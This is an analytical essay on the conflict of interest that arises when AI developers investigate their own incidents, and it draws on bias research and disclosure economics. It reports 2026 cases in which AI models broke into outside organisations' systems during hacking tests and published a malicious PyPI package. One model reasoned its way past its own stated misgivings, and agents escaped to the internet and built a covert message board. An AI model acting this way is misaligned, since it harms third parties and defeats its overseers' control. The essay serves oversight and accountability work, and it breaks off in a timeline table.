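# Conflicts of interest when AI developers investigate their own failures

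## What happens when an AI developer investigates itself

When an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits, the developer that trained it usually runs the investigation. The developer has the model and the logs, and employs most of the people who understand them. It also stands to lose money, customers or time if the investigation reaches certain conclusions. Medicine and accounting have had rules for such conflicts of interest for decades. In AI, the issue became pressing in the summer of 2026.

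On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude had broken into the systems of three other organisations during tests of its hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and fetch a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because test environments belonging to an outside partner, Irregular, were misconfigured. In one run, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the roughly one hour it was online.

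Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models only after its rival OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Staff began the search on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, and started notifying the victims on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations they managed to reach had noticed anything. The public therefore learned of the break-ins from the company whose models had carried them out, and that company chose how and when to disclose them.

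The main evidence in such a case is the transcript of a model run, which records the model's actions and, usually, the text it wrote before each one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, likens this text, called the chain of thought, to "thinking aloud". It can be revealing. Early in the PyPI run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. But a chain of thought may not reflect what drove the action, and Anthropic acknowledged in September that models do not always put everything relevant into it. Transcripts are also long, as these runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

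### Six decisions

At AI developers today, company employees nearly always decide whether an event counts as an incident, what falls in scope, which evidence to keep, what the cause was, what to publish and what to repair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one exception, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a Claude model's unauthorised actions itself. The institute could do so because it had run the test of the model.

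Whether a developer treats something as an incident depends first on the staff who see the early signs. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting online against the rules. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers its response to safety incidents, according to its *Voluntary commitments*. Both companies have a reason not to call something an incident, because doing so creates pressure to tell victims, officials and the press. Delay can also bring criticism, as when Philadelphia police faulted Anthropic for taking two months to report that one of its models had filed a false tip about an unsolved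 homicide, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Scope means the dates, systems and questions that the investigation may examine. In July, Anthropic chose to examine 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it later chose to widen the search to about 481 million transcripts. A developer may also set the scope when it invites outsiders to investigate. OpenAI fixed the dates for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A developer has more to lose if an investigation finds that the problem is older or wider than the event that exposed it. One bad test is embarrassing, but the same behaviour across several models and months of training calls the whole product line into question.

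The developer holds the evidence from the start, and ordinary engineering can destroy it. When OpenAI rebuilt a software server in July to close a security hole, it also wiped the message board that its agents had made there. OpenAI described this as a side effect of the repair. It could still date the first message to 12 May, so some record survived elsewhere. An outsider who arrives later has only the evidence that is left. A company would least like to find records in its own files showing that somebody saw the warning signs and let the run continue.

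The next step, identifying the cause, requires the most judgement. A root cause is the underlying condition that would have to change to prevent a recurrence, rather than the event that triggered the failure. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, traced all the Claude break-ins to one root cause, the partner's misconfiguration. Closing the open connection would have prevented these break-ins, but a model that would attack real companies through one open connection would still do so if it found another.

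Anthropic's investigators chose between these readings themselves. In July they judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds and runs a model, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. In September they put more of the blame on the model's reasoning and reported that they could not find a single root cause for it in training. The difference matters commercially because a wrong network setting is cheap to correct and partly another firm's fault, while a flaw in training is in models that customers are paying for.

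In July, Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked. OpenAI faced stronger demands for disclosure. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that John Schulman, a co-founder who has since left the company, wanted a detailed transcript. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. Forlini noted that the company's technical report, released in August, left out the prompt that researchers had given the agents. A company has a strong incentive to withhold details that show its monitoring was poor. It also has legitimate reasons to withhold trade secrets, victims' data and details of unpatched security holes, and readers usually cannot tell which reason explains an omission.

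The cause that an investigation identifies determines the repair, and some repairs cost far more than others. Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also decides who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. The most costly finding would be a fault that only retraining or a long halt could fix, so anyone who must pay for the repair has a reason to prefer a cause that is cheaper to fix.

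### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) wrote about doctors and researchers with money at stake. Spevick (2003) quotes his definition in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*. The primary interest is what a professional's judgement ought to serve, which is the patient's health for a doctor and sound results for a researcher. A conflict of interest exists under conditions where that judgement "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as money. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, builds on this and defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of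 such undue influence on judgement or action.

The committee defined a conflict of interest by the risk of influence, so a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone. A developer that publishes every damaging fact within a day had the same conflict as one that hides them. The committee counted professional advancement and personal recognition as secondary interests, along with money, and regarded most such aims as legitimate within limits. They become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest, which in an incident investigation is to find the true cause and tell the people who need to know it.

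People accused of a conflict of interest often answer that money would never sway them. The committee thought this missed the point, because outsiders can rarely establish motives, and the motives of institutions are even less clear than those of individuals. Another answer is that the decision should be judged on its merits, whatever interests lay behind it. That works only if somebody competent can check the decision in time. A medical study may do harm before anyone can check it, and so may a diagnosis of an AI model's behaviour that rests on unpublished transcripts.

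A conflict of interest is also different from fraud, honest error and lack of skill, though it can be mistaken for any of them. Fraud is the act of hiding or inventing evidence. The committee held that once a secondary interest has distorted a judgement, the matter becomes a different kind of offence, such as misconduct, and calls for different procedures. Honest error can happen without any secondary interest. Anthropic's July search missed a batch of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth break-in, and the company blamed a quick automated search. An investigator with nothing at stake might have missed the batch under the same deadline. Better training or tools can fix a lack of skill, but they don't remove a conflict. These problems can be hard to tell apart from outside, though, because any of them can lead to a report that is more favourable to the company than the facts justify.

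Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee judged the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. It judged the possible harm by the importance of the primary interest, how widely the consequences spread, and how accountable the decision-maker is to others. A developer's self-investigation looks severe by most of these measures. The investigators are employees, they have discretion over all six decisions, and often nobody outside the company reviews the result. In clinical trials, an independent monitoring board can reduce that discretion if its members have no conflicts of their own.

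### What the company stands to lose

A developer's most obvious interest is in protecting its revenue. Two of the three Claude models in the July report, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were production models, and one of OpenAI's was already available to the public. A developer that finds fault with such a model is criticizing its own product. Developers also have an interest in limiting their liability. One Claude model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's production data, and an admission that better checks would have prevented this could be used against Anthropic in a lawsuit. Anthropic still acknowledged that measures such as validating internet access and real-time monitoring could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

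A developer has more at stake in investigating itself when it is preparing to sell shares. Anthropic filed publicly for a share sale in October 2026, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names the law firms working on listings for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. Anthropic told investors in the filing that its models might advance faster than its safety measures, making "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely and hurting the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the warnings extend to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

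Companies selling shares must disclose their risks, which discourages concealment. But a general warning about the whole technology does a company little harm, while a specific finding that a named product has a defect may do a great deal. The same filing shows why regulation belongs on the list, because a bad enough incident can lead to rules the company would have to follow.

Rivalry puts developers under time pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Any pause for repairs would then look like falling behind. Rivalry can also affect how a developer describes its failures. Anthropic ended its July account with a list of ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, most of them flattering to Anthropic. The list had some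 substance, however. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) covers disclosures about models from four developers in under three weeks, and its editor also insisted that the controls had failed in different ways.

Staff careers are a final source of conflict. The people who trained the model, set up the test or designed the monitoring may be the only ones able to explain what went wrong, and they may be blamed for it. Anthropic invoked the "blameless postmortem", an engineering custom of studying a failure without assigning personal fault. This reduces the pressure on individuals but does not change the company's own interests.

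### Two positions

Critics hold that no company should have the last word on its own failures. In August, Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins, argued in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public knows of the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They object that the firms racing to build the models also judge their safety, decide which failures matter and determine what everyone else hears. They point out that Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is fit to fly, and that public companies do not sign off their own audits. They credit OpenAI and Anthropic for coming forward but deny that voluntary disclosure amounts to a safety system. They also advocate the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent verifiers.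 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* uses the same homework image to make a similar complaint about decisions to release a model.

The opposing position starts from the developer's ability to do the work. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and identified three intrusions within two days, when the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. Its later tests re-ran its own models from chosen points in the transcripts and examined their internal activity, which requires access to the models. Even Freedman and Hadfield grant that most of the expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies. A developer also has reason to get the answer right, since a fault it misdiagnoses may return in a larger model and do more damage. On this view, the disclosures of 2026 are evidence that self-investigation can produce findings that hurt the company. If outsiders treat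 each disclosure as an admission of guilt, companies may make fewer of them, a worry that METR's investigators had in mind as they negotiated the wording of their own report.

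## How an interest in the outcome biases an investigator's judgement

An investigator can reach a finding that suits the company without lying. In experiments since the 1990s, people who took one side of a dispute, even a side assigned at random, tended to read the evidence in its favour and to believe their conclusions. Psychologists call this self-serving bias, or role-induced bias when it comes from a person's job rather than from hope of gain. It matters for AI incidents because the same facts often support more than one finding.

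### One incident, two findings

In one run, a misconfigured test gave Claude access to the real internet, and Claude published a malicious package on PyPI despite its own written misgivings.

Suppose two investigators accept all of this. One asks how the package got out. She finds the open connection within hours, sees an obvious repair, and reports a misconfigured test. The other asks why the model went ahead after noticing the danger. He has to re-run it from that point many times, make the signs of a real network clearer, and try other models. If the model still publishes when the signs are clear, he reports a reckless model. His finding is consistent with hers, but he reached it by continuing to investigate after she stopped. Anthropic moved part of the way from her finding to his between July and September.

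The two differ on which hypothesis to try first. Starting with the network is good engineering because it is quick to check, but a starting belief tends to last. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which people questioned suspects about a staged theft. The researchers told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and told others 20%, which substantially affected what the interrogators believed after the questioning. People who only heard recordings also judged more suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt (40%) than when the interrogator had not (30%), though the difference was not significant at the usual threshold.

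Investigators must also decide how much proof each hypothesis needs. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviews research finding that people with a stake in a conclusion focus on evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically. A team that hopes its model wasn't at fault might immediately accept a log showing an open connection as the explanation. If the model then misbehaves in three of ten re-runs, the same team might question whether the re-runs were faithful and whether ten are enough. Those questions are fair, but a biased team doesn't examine its preferred explanation in the same way.

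A team stops investigating when it is satisfied with an explanation, since nothing in the evidence marks the end point. It is satisfied sooner when the explanation is welcome. The investigator who found the open connection already has a true cause and a repair, while her colleague has weeks of work ahead and may end up with nothing he can prove.

Bias can also affect how a report words the severity of a failure. It can say that a model "reached external systems" or that it "broke into three companies", and both may be accurate. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues note that people are more cautious about indulging a bias when they make a proposal themselves than when they approve someone else's. An investigator might therefore approve a mild sentence from the communications office that she would not have written herself.

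### Experiments on people given a side

In the best-known experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*) had pairs of people negotiate a settlement between a motorcyclist and the driver he was suing for $100,000. By Autor's account, both people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other had the same file. Each guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a small bonus if the guess was within $5,000. Some learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after reading it and guessing.

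In a series of experiments on settling lawsuits, plaintiffs' guesses at the award averaged almost twice those of defendants (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*). Pairs who knew their sides before reading the case file failed to settle more often than pairs who learned them afterward, probably because people find it easier to read a file in a biased way than to revise a fair reading later.

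The effect on settlements may be small, however. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and found a much weaker result in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighs rival explanations against the data, gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. They still counted the replication as a success, partly because biased weighing of the arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements they saw.

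Evidence for bias in the judgements themselves is stronger. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students play either counsel for one side or the judge in an insider-trading case in class, and then predict the result. About half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of those who had played the judge and a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Most students completed the whole exercise in 40 minutes or less.

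The closest match to an internal investigation is a study by Simon, Stenstrom and Read, which Engel and Glöckner (2014) describe in *Role Induced Bias in Court*. Participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. The researchers told them to be fair and objective, but the participants leaned towards their own side and came to want it to win.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap was modest, but it came from just a line of text about an imaginary client. The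 auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron and shut down after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

In the same experiment, some auditors worked out the right accounting themselves before judging the company's version, and others judged the company's version first. The order made no difference to how often they approved it, which counts against the worry about sentences that somebody else drafts.

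To find where the bias came from, the same researchers ran two more experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers. Some played the buyer or seller of a fictional company, and others advised one of them. Each adviser then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and in the first experiment advisers could earn an extra $3 by coming within $3 million of that figure. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

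Tying an adviser's pay to the client's success did not significantly widen the gap between the two sides' estimates. Advisers on a flat fee favoured the client even though they gained nothing by it. In the last experiment everyone was on a flat fee, and sellers' advisers still gave estimates about $5 million higher than buyers' advisers did. The gap did not differ significantly between advisers who had chatted with the client, sat beside them or never met them. If this holds for AI developers, taking shares and bonuses away from the people who investigate incidents would leave much of the bias in place, because working for one side is enough to produce it.

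The advisers also misjudged their own bias. Buyers' advisers in the flat-fee and incentive experiment thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

### How far this applies to engineers

Most of these participants were students or paid volunteers who had little at stake and about an hour for the task. They worked from a fixed file and could not test their conclusions. A team investigating an AI failure has weeks, and its members can argue with each other and run the model again. They usually want to fix the fault, and an engineer who blames the wrong part may see the same failure recur.

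Professional norms also have some influence. The auditors who thought the company had hired them still rejected its accounting 71% of the time, although the cases were deliberately aggressive. Spamann points out that a 30-point gap between the two sides is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

Experience offers limited protection against this bias. Babcock and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that seasoned trial lawyers and pay negotiators are prone to it too. They argue that to unlearn it, a litigant would have to lose repeatedly and blame their own judgement rather than the judge. Engineers get better feedback on a network fault, which reappears as soon as someone runs the test. But a bad tendency in a model may stay hidden until a rare situation brings it out, and by then the team may have moved on to another model. The wish to fix things can also add to the bias,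 since it draws people towards faults they know how to fix.

Evidence from the workplace is mixed. Studies of whether large consulting fees swayed auditors have reached conflicting conclusions, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, gives firmer evidence of bias. None of the laboratory studies tested engineers investigating a failure of their own product. These engineers are probably biased in the same direction, but the size of the bias is unknown.

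### Moral seduction

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues wanted to explain how respected accounting firms had come to approve false accounts. They argued that pressure to slant conclusions builds up gradually and that most professionals do not notice it, a process they called "moral seduction". They rejected the idea that most of the accountants had knowingly sold out.

The researchers describe how an auditor's judgement might deteriorate over four years. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and objecting would mean explaining why last year's version was acceptable. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, auditor and client are hiding what they did. This sequence is a hypothesis based on laboratory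 findings and public scandals, and the researchers did not observe any firm going through it.

Something similar could happen at an AI developer. A team that blames one escape on a configuration fault has a reason to explain the next one the same way, because a different explanation would cast doubt on the first. Each report might be defensible on its own, and only someone who read them together might notice the pattern.

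If moral seduction is common, looking for guilty individuals will miss most of it. At hearings in 2000, members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for an email or memo that would prove auditors were deliberately biased. The industry answered that there was no evidence of a single audit tainted by consulting work. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the accountants' professional body, testified: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Shamis may have been sincere. People who do not know they are biased do not write incriminating memos, so a lack of such memos in a developer's files would be little evidence that its findings were sound.

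### Pressure from the organisation

Who receives the findings also affects an investigator's judgement. People who must justify themselves to a powerful audience with known views tend to shift towards those views, often without realising it, and then find reasons for the shift. An investigator who reports to the executive responsible for the model, or for its release date, has such an audience. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think people reason more carefully when they answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they cannot guess.

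A separate internal unit does not solve the problem if senior managers can overrule it. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. The firm's top management overruled the group's recommendations about the Enron account.

When a lawsuit is likely, a company often has its lawyers direct the investigation to keep the results from its opponents in court. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal inquiry. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an opponent can demand the server logs, but usually not an engineer's confidential explanation of them to the lawyers.

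A related rule protects documents that a party prepares for litigation, but a company can lose that protection if it would have produced much the same document anyway. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on the bank's data breach for roughly that reason. Companies therefore have an incentive to run the inquiry through lawyers from the start, show the results to few people and write little down. A lawyer who tells engineers not to speculate in writing about flaws in training is doing the job properly, but speculation is how a team starts testing an awkward hypothesis. Engineers who never see the analysis also cannot correct it or learn from it. However, employees may speak more frankly when privilege keeps their words confidential, which was part of the court's reasoning in *Upjohn*.

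Some evidence never reaches the investigators because staff withhold it. An employee who raises bad news disappoints people they work with every day, and may immediately lose income or standing. Staying silent carries only an uncertain risk of being found out later, and people facing that choice tend to take the risk, as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues note. Blameless postmortems do more for someone who fears punishment for a mistake than for someone who fears becoming known as the person who held up the release.

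### What reduces the bias

Paying people to be accurate has not removed the bias. The advisers in the company-sale experiment showed it despite a financial incentive to give a neutral valuation. Engel and Glöckner found that mock prosecutors and defence lawyers remained biased even when offered a substantial payment for correctly predicting the court's ruling. People who sincerely believe a biased answer will give it even when they are trying to be accurate.

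Warnings have done little better. Before some students made their predictions, Spamann reminded them that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, though the sample was too small to rule out a real benefit. Babcock and colleagues recount earlier work in which litigants who were told about self-serving bias expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune.

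Another common remedy is to disclose the conflict so that the audience can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make advice worse. The figures here are from Cain's dissertation of the same title. Some of the 147 student participants briefly saw jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, from about three feet away and guessed their value, earning more for accuracy. Others examined the jars closely and advised the guessers.

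| What the advisers earned more for | Did the guesser know? | Average advice | Guesser's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | $5.25 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $5.14 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a reason to inflate the value inflated it more when the guessers knew about that reason. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Because the students tended to undervalue the jars, inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value, which made the result harder to interpret. The researchers therefore ran a second study in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of real houses. Advisers with an incentive to aim high suggested $236,137 on average when the incentive was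 secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften the harm from disclosure. They reply that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research finding that a Massachusetts law on disclosing drug companies' payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, while a federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment. A developer should still say that its own employees ran an investigation, but readers will not know how far to discount the findings.

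The most encouraging result came from asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock and colleagues ran the motorcycle case with 98 business students and had half of them do this before negotiating. Without the list, plaintiffs' guesses at the judge's award exceeded defendants' by about $21,800. The exercise reduced that gap to about $4,700, too small to distinguish from zero, and cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Spamann mentions another method that worked, in which people estimated the probability of each part of a problem separately and then saw what their answers implied when combined. Both studies used people without legal training, and a practised team might learn to complete the exercises without thinking seriously about them.

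A developer could adapt the exercise with little effort. Before naming a cause, the team would have to write out the strongest case that the model was at fault rather than the test, and list the experiments that could settle the question. It could also give the evidence to colleagues who didn't help build the model, and ask them to write down their interpretation before hearing the team's. These steps would help honest investigators catch their own bias, but only if the company opens an investigation and gives the team time to run the experiments.

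## When a company gains by not looking or not telling

Even if its investigators are fair, a company can avoid an unwelcome finding by never asking them to look, or it can keep what they find secret. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki and turned it into a message board. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Economists and legal scholars have modelled both choices, and their models help explain when a company will look for its own failures and when it will disclose them.

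### Why silence ought to look suspicious

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a company might be unable to hide bad news, even if no law requires disclosure. Suppose every developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. A developer can prove its score or stay silent, but it cannot fake one. Customers pay more for safer models.

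If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume each one had the average score, 50. A developer that scored 80 would therefore publish its score, and so would every other developer above 50. Customers would then assume that any silent developer scored 25, the average of the scores below 50, so developers between 25 and 50 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the scale until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

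The argument that companies will disclose voluntarily depends on strong assumptions. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) names two: disclosure costs nothing, and customers know that the company has the information. If disclosure is costly, companies whose results fall below some threshold keep quiet. An AI developer that publishes an incident may face lawsuits, lose sales and help its competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can warn the world about a dangerous capability only by revealing that it has made progress. A rival may respond by making its next research investment sooner. This hurts advanced laboratories most, so they withhold warnings more often. Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, voluntary warnings reduce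 the expected risk even though they spur rivals on.

### When outsiders cannot tell what the company knows

The other assumption fails more often in AI, because customers rarely know whether a developer has evidence of a failure, and a developer without any cannot prove it. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied a seller in this position. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the general result that unravelling stops because a company with unfavourable evidence can pretend to have none.

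Let p be the probability that a developer has evidence of its safety score. Developers without evidence have to stay silent. A developer with evidence publishes its score if it is above t, the score customers assume when they hear nothing, and stays silent if it is below.

Customers understand this, so t has to match the true average among silent developers. Those without evidence make up a share 1 − p of all developers and average 50. Those hiding a score below t make up a share p × t/100 and average t/2. The combined average must equal t:

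[(1 − p) × 50 + (p × t/100) × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t/100] = t

Writing s for t/100 and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, ps² + 2(1 − p)s − (1 − p) = 0. Its positive solution is:

t = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

| Chance that a developer holds evidence (p) | Developers hide scores below (t) | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
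|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

When half of developers hold evidence, one with a score of 40 can stay silent and be mistaken for a developer that has none. When 90% hold evidence, customers assume that a silent developer scores only 24, so the developer with a score of 40 is better off publishing. A rule that made developers keep logs and investigate failures would therefore lead to more disclosure even if publication stayed voluntary, because fewer developers could plausibly claim ignorance.

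Such a rule would not necessarily reduce the number of developers that hide a score. About a fifth of all developers do so at both 50% and 90%, because more of them have a score to hide at 90%. But the hidden scores are much lower at 90%. The worst results, which the public most needs, are the last to come out.

The model also depends on customers noticing when a company says nothing. Customers comparing two products can see that one has no safety score, but if they have never heard of an incident, they have no reason to wonder why nobody has reported it.

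Real developers can also publish part of what they have. OpenAI wrote at length about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while the wiki takeover remained secret. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That statement was compatible with the wiki takeover, whether or not OpenAI knew of it by then. A reader who took the first disclosure as a sign that there was nothing more to disclose would have been wrong.

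### Punishing silence

Penalties meant to discourage concealment can backfire. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a 2017 paper by Dye in which a seller who hides bad news must compensate the buyer if a court finds out. Higher damages can lead to less disclosure because buyers who expect compensation are partly insured against a bad purchase, so they will pay more to a seller who says nothing. This could apply to people buying shares in an AI company, but not to a company like Hugging Face, which suffered the attack without having bought anything from OpenAI's research team.

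The same paper describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) in which a company that hides bad news also risks its reputation. Companies in that model publish good news and very bad news, and hide the news in between. OpenAI's behaviour looks more like this model than Dye's original. It disclosed an attack that had compromised another company's production systems, but kept quiet about a takeover that did far less damage. Two incidents are too few to test a theory, but they suggest that moderately serious failures may be the most likely to stay hidden.

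Securities law requires companies to describe their important risks in filings to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. In 1,049 cases the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and in only 99 of these (9%) did the risk appear in its later filings. The figure shows that an incident seldom changes what a company tells its shareholders, but it does not measure concealment, because some of the remaining incidents were probably too small to matter to investors.

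### Why a company might not search

Dye treated the chance of holding evidence as fixed, but a company can lower it by not looking. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen examined the incentive not to look in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). She and Reinier Kraakman developed the idea in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), which looked at strict liability, a rule that makes companies liable for their employees' offences no matter how careful the companies have been.

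Under this rule, a company that monitors its staff affects its legal bill in two opposite ways. Monitoring deters some offences, which lowers the bill. It also raises the bill by making the authorities more likely to learn of the offences that still happen, because prosecutors can demand the company's records and employees may report what they know. Arlen and Kraakman call this second effect the liability enhancement effect.

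In their example, a company's employees commit five offences if nobody monitors them, and each offence has a one in five chance of detection, so the company can expect to pay one fine. Monitoring cuts the offences to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two, so the company can expect to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. It therefore loses less money by not monitoring, however large the fine is.

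An AI developer deciding whether to search old transcripts faces a similar calculation, except that the benefit comes from repairing the model rather than from deterring staff. Suppose a failure would cost the developer 100 in fines, damages and lost business if outsiders found out. Without a search, the chance that they find out is 10%. A search raises it to 60%, because it leaves a list of suspicious runs and a team who have read them. Repairing the fault is worth 30 to the developer.

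Searching raises the expected sanction from 10 to 60. The extra 50 is more than the repair is worth, so the developer does not search. A larger sanction would strengthen the incentive not to search. If the sanction were 50 instead of 100, searching would add 25 to the expected sanction, and the developer would search.

Now suppose a developer that reports its own failure pays only 30. If it searches, it can expect to pay 18 (60% of 30), only 8 more than the 10 it can expect to pay if it never looks. The repair is worth 30, so it searches. It would still search even if reporting made the sanction certain, because the extra cost would then be 20.

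Arlen and Kraakman favoured high penalties that are reduced, but not eliminated, when a company monitors, investigates and reports, so that companies would still pay for the harm they cause and try to prevent it. Aviation's protections for people who report their own mistakes rest on similar reasoning. The main difficulty is that a court or regulator has to decide what counts as a proper search, and a company might run a token one to earn the reduction. Arlen and Kraakman thought that even a badly specified duty would lead companies to do some policing, whereas under strict liability they might do none.

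Nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI developer, and the numbers in the transcript example are invented. The example also assumes that managers suspect something and weigh whether to look, though often they may suspect nothing. It is still useful because it shows that what would have to change is the gap between what a company loses when it finds its own failure and what it loses when it never looks.

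### The order of disclosure in July 2026

However, a developer also has selfish reasons to investigate and disclose its failures. A repeated failure may harm it more than the first one did. Victims may go public before the company does, and staff may leak. A company that admits a failure may also earn trust. People who are content to leave investigations to developers rely on these pressures, and the events of July 2026 tested each of them to some extent. Most of the dates given below for events up to 21 July come from OpenAI's technical report.

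| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI flags unusual network activity by agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents exploit another flaw in the same software and reach the internet. |
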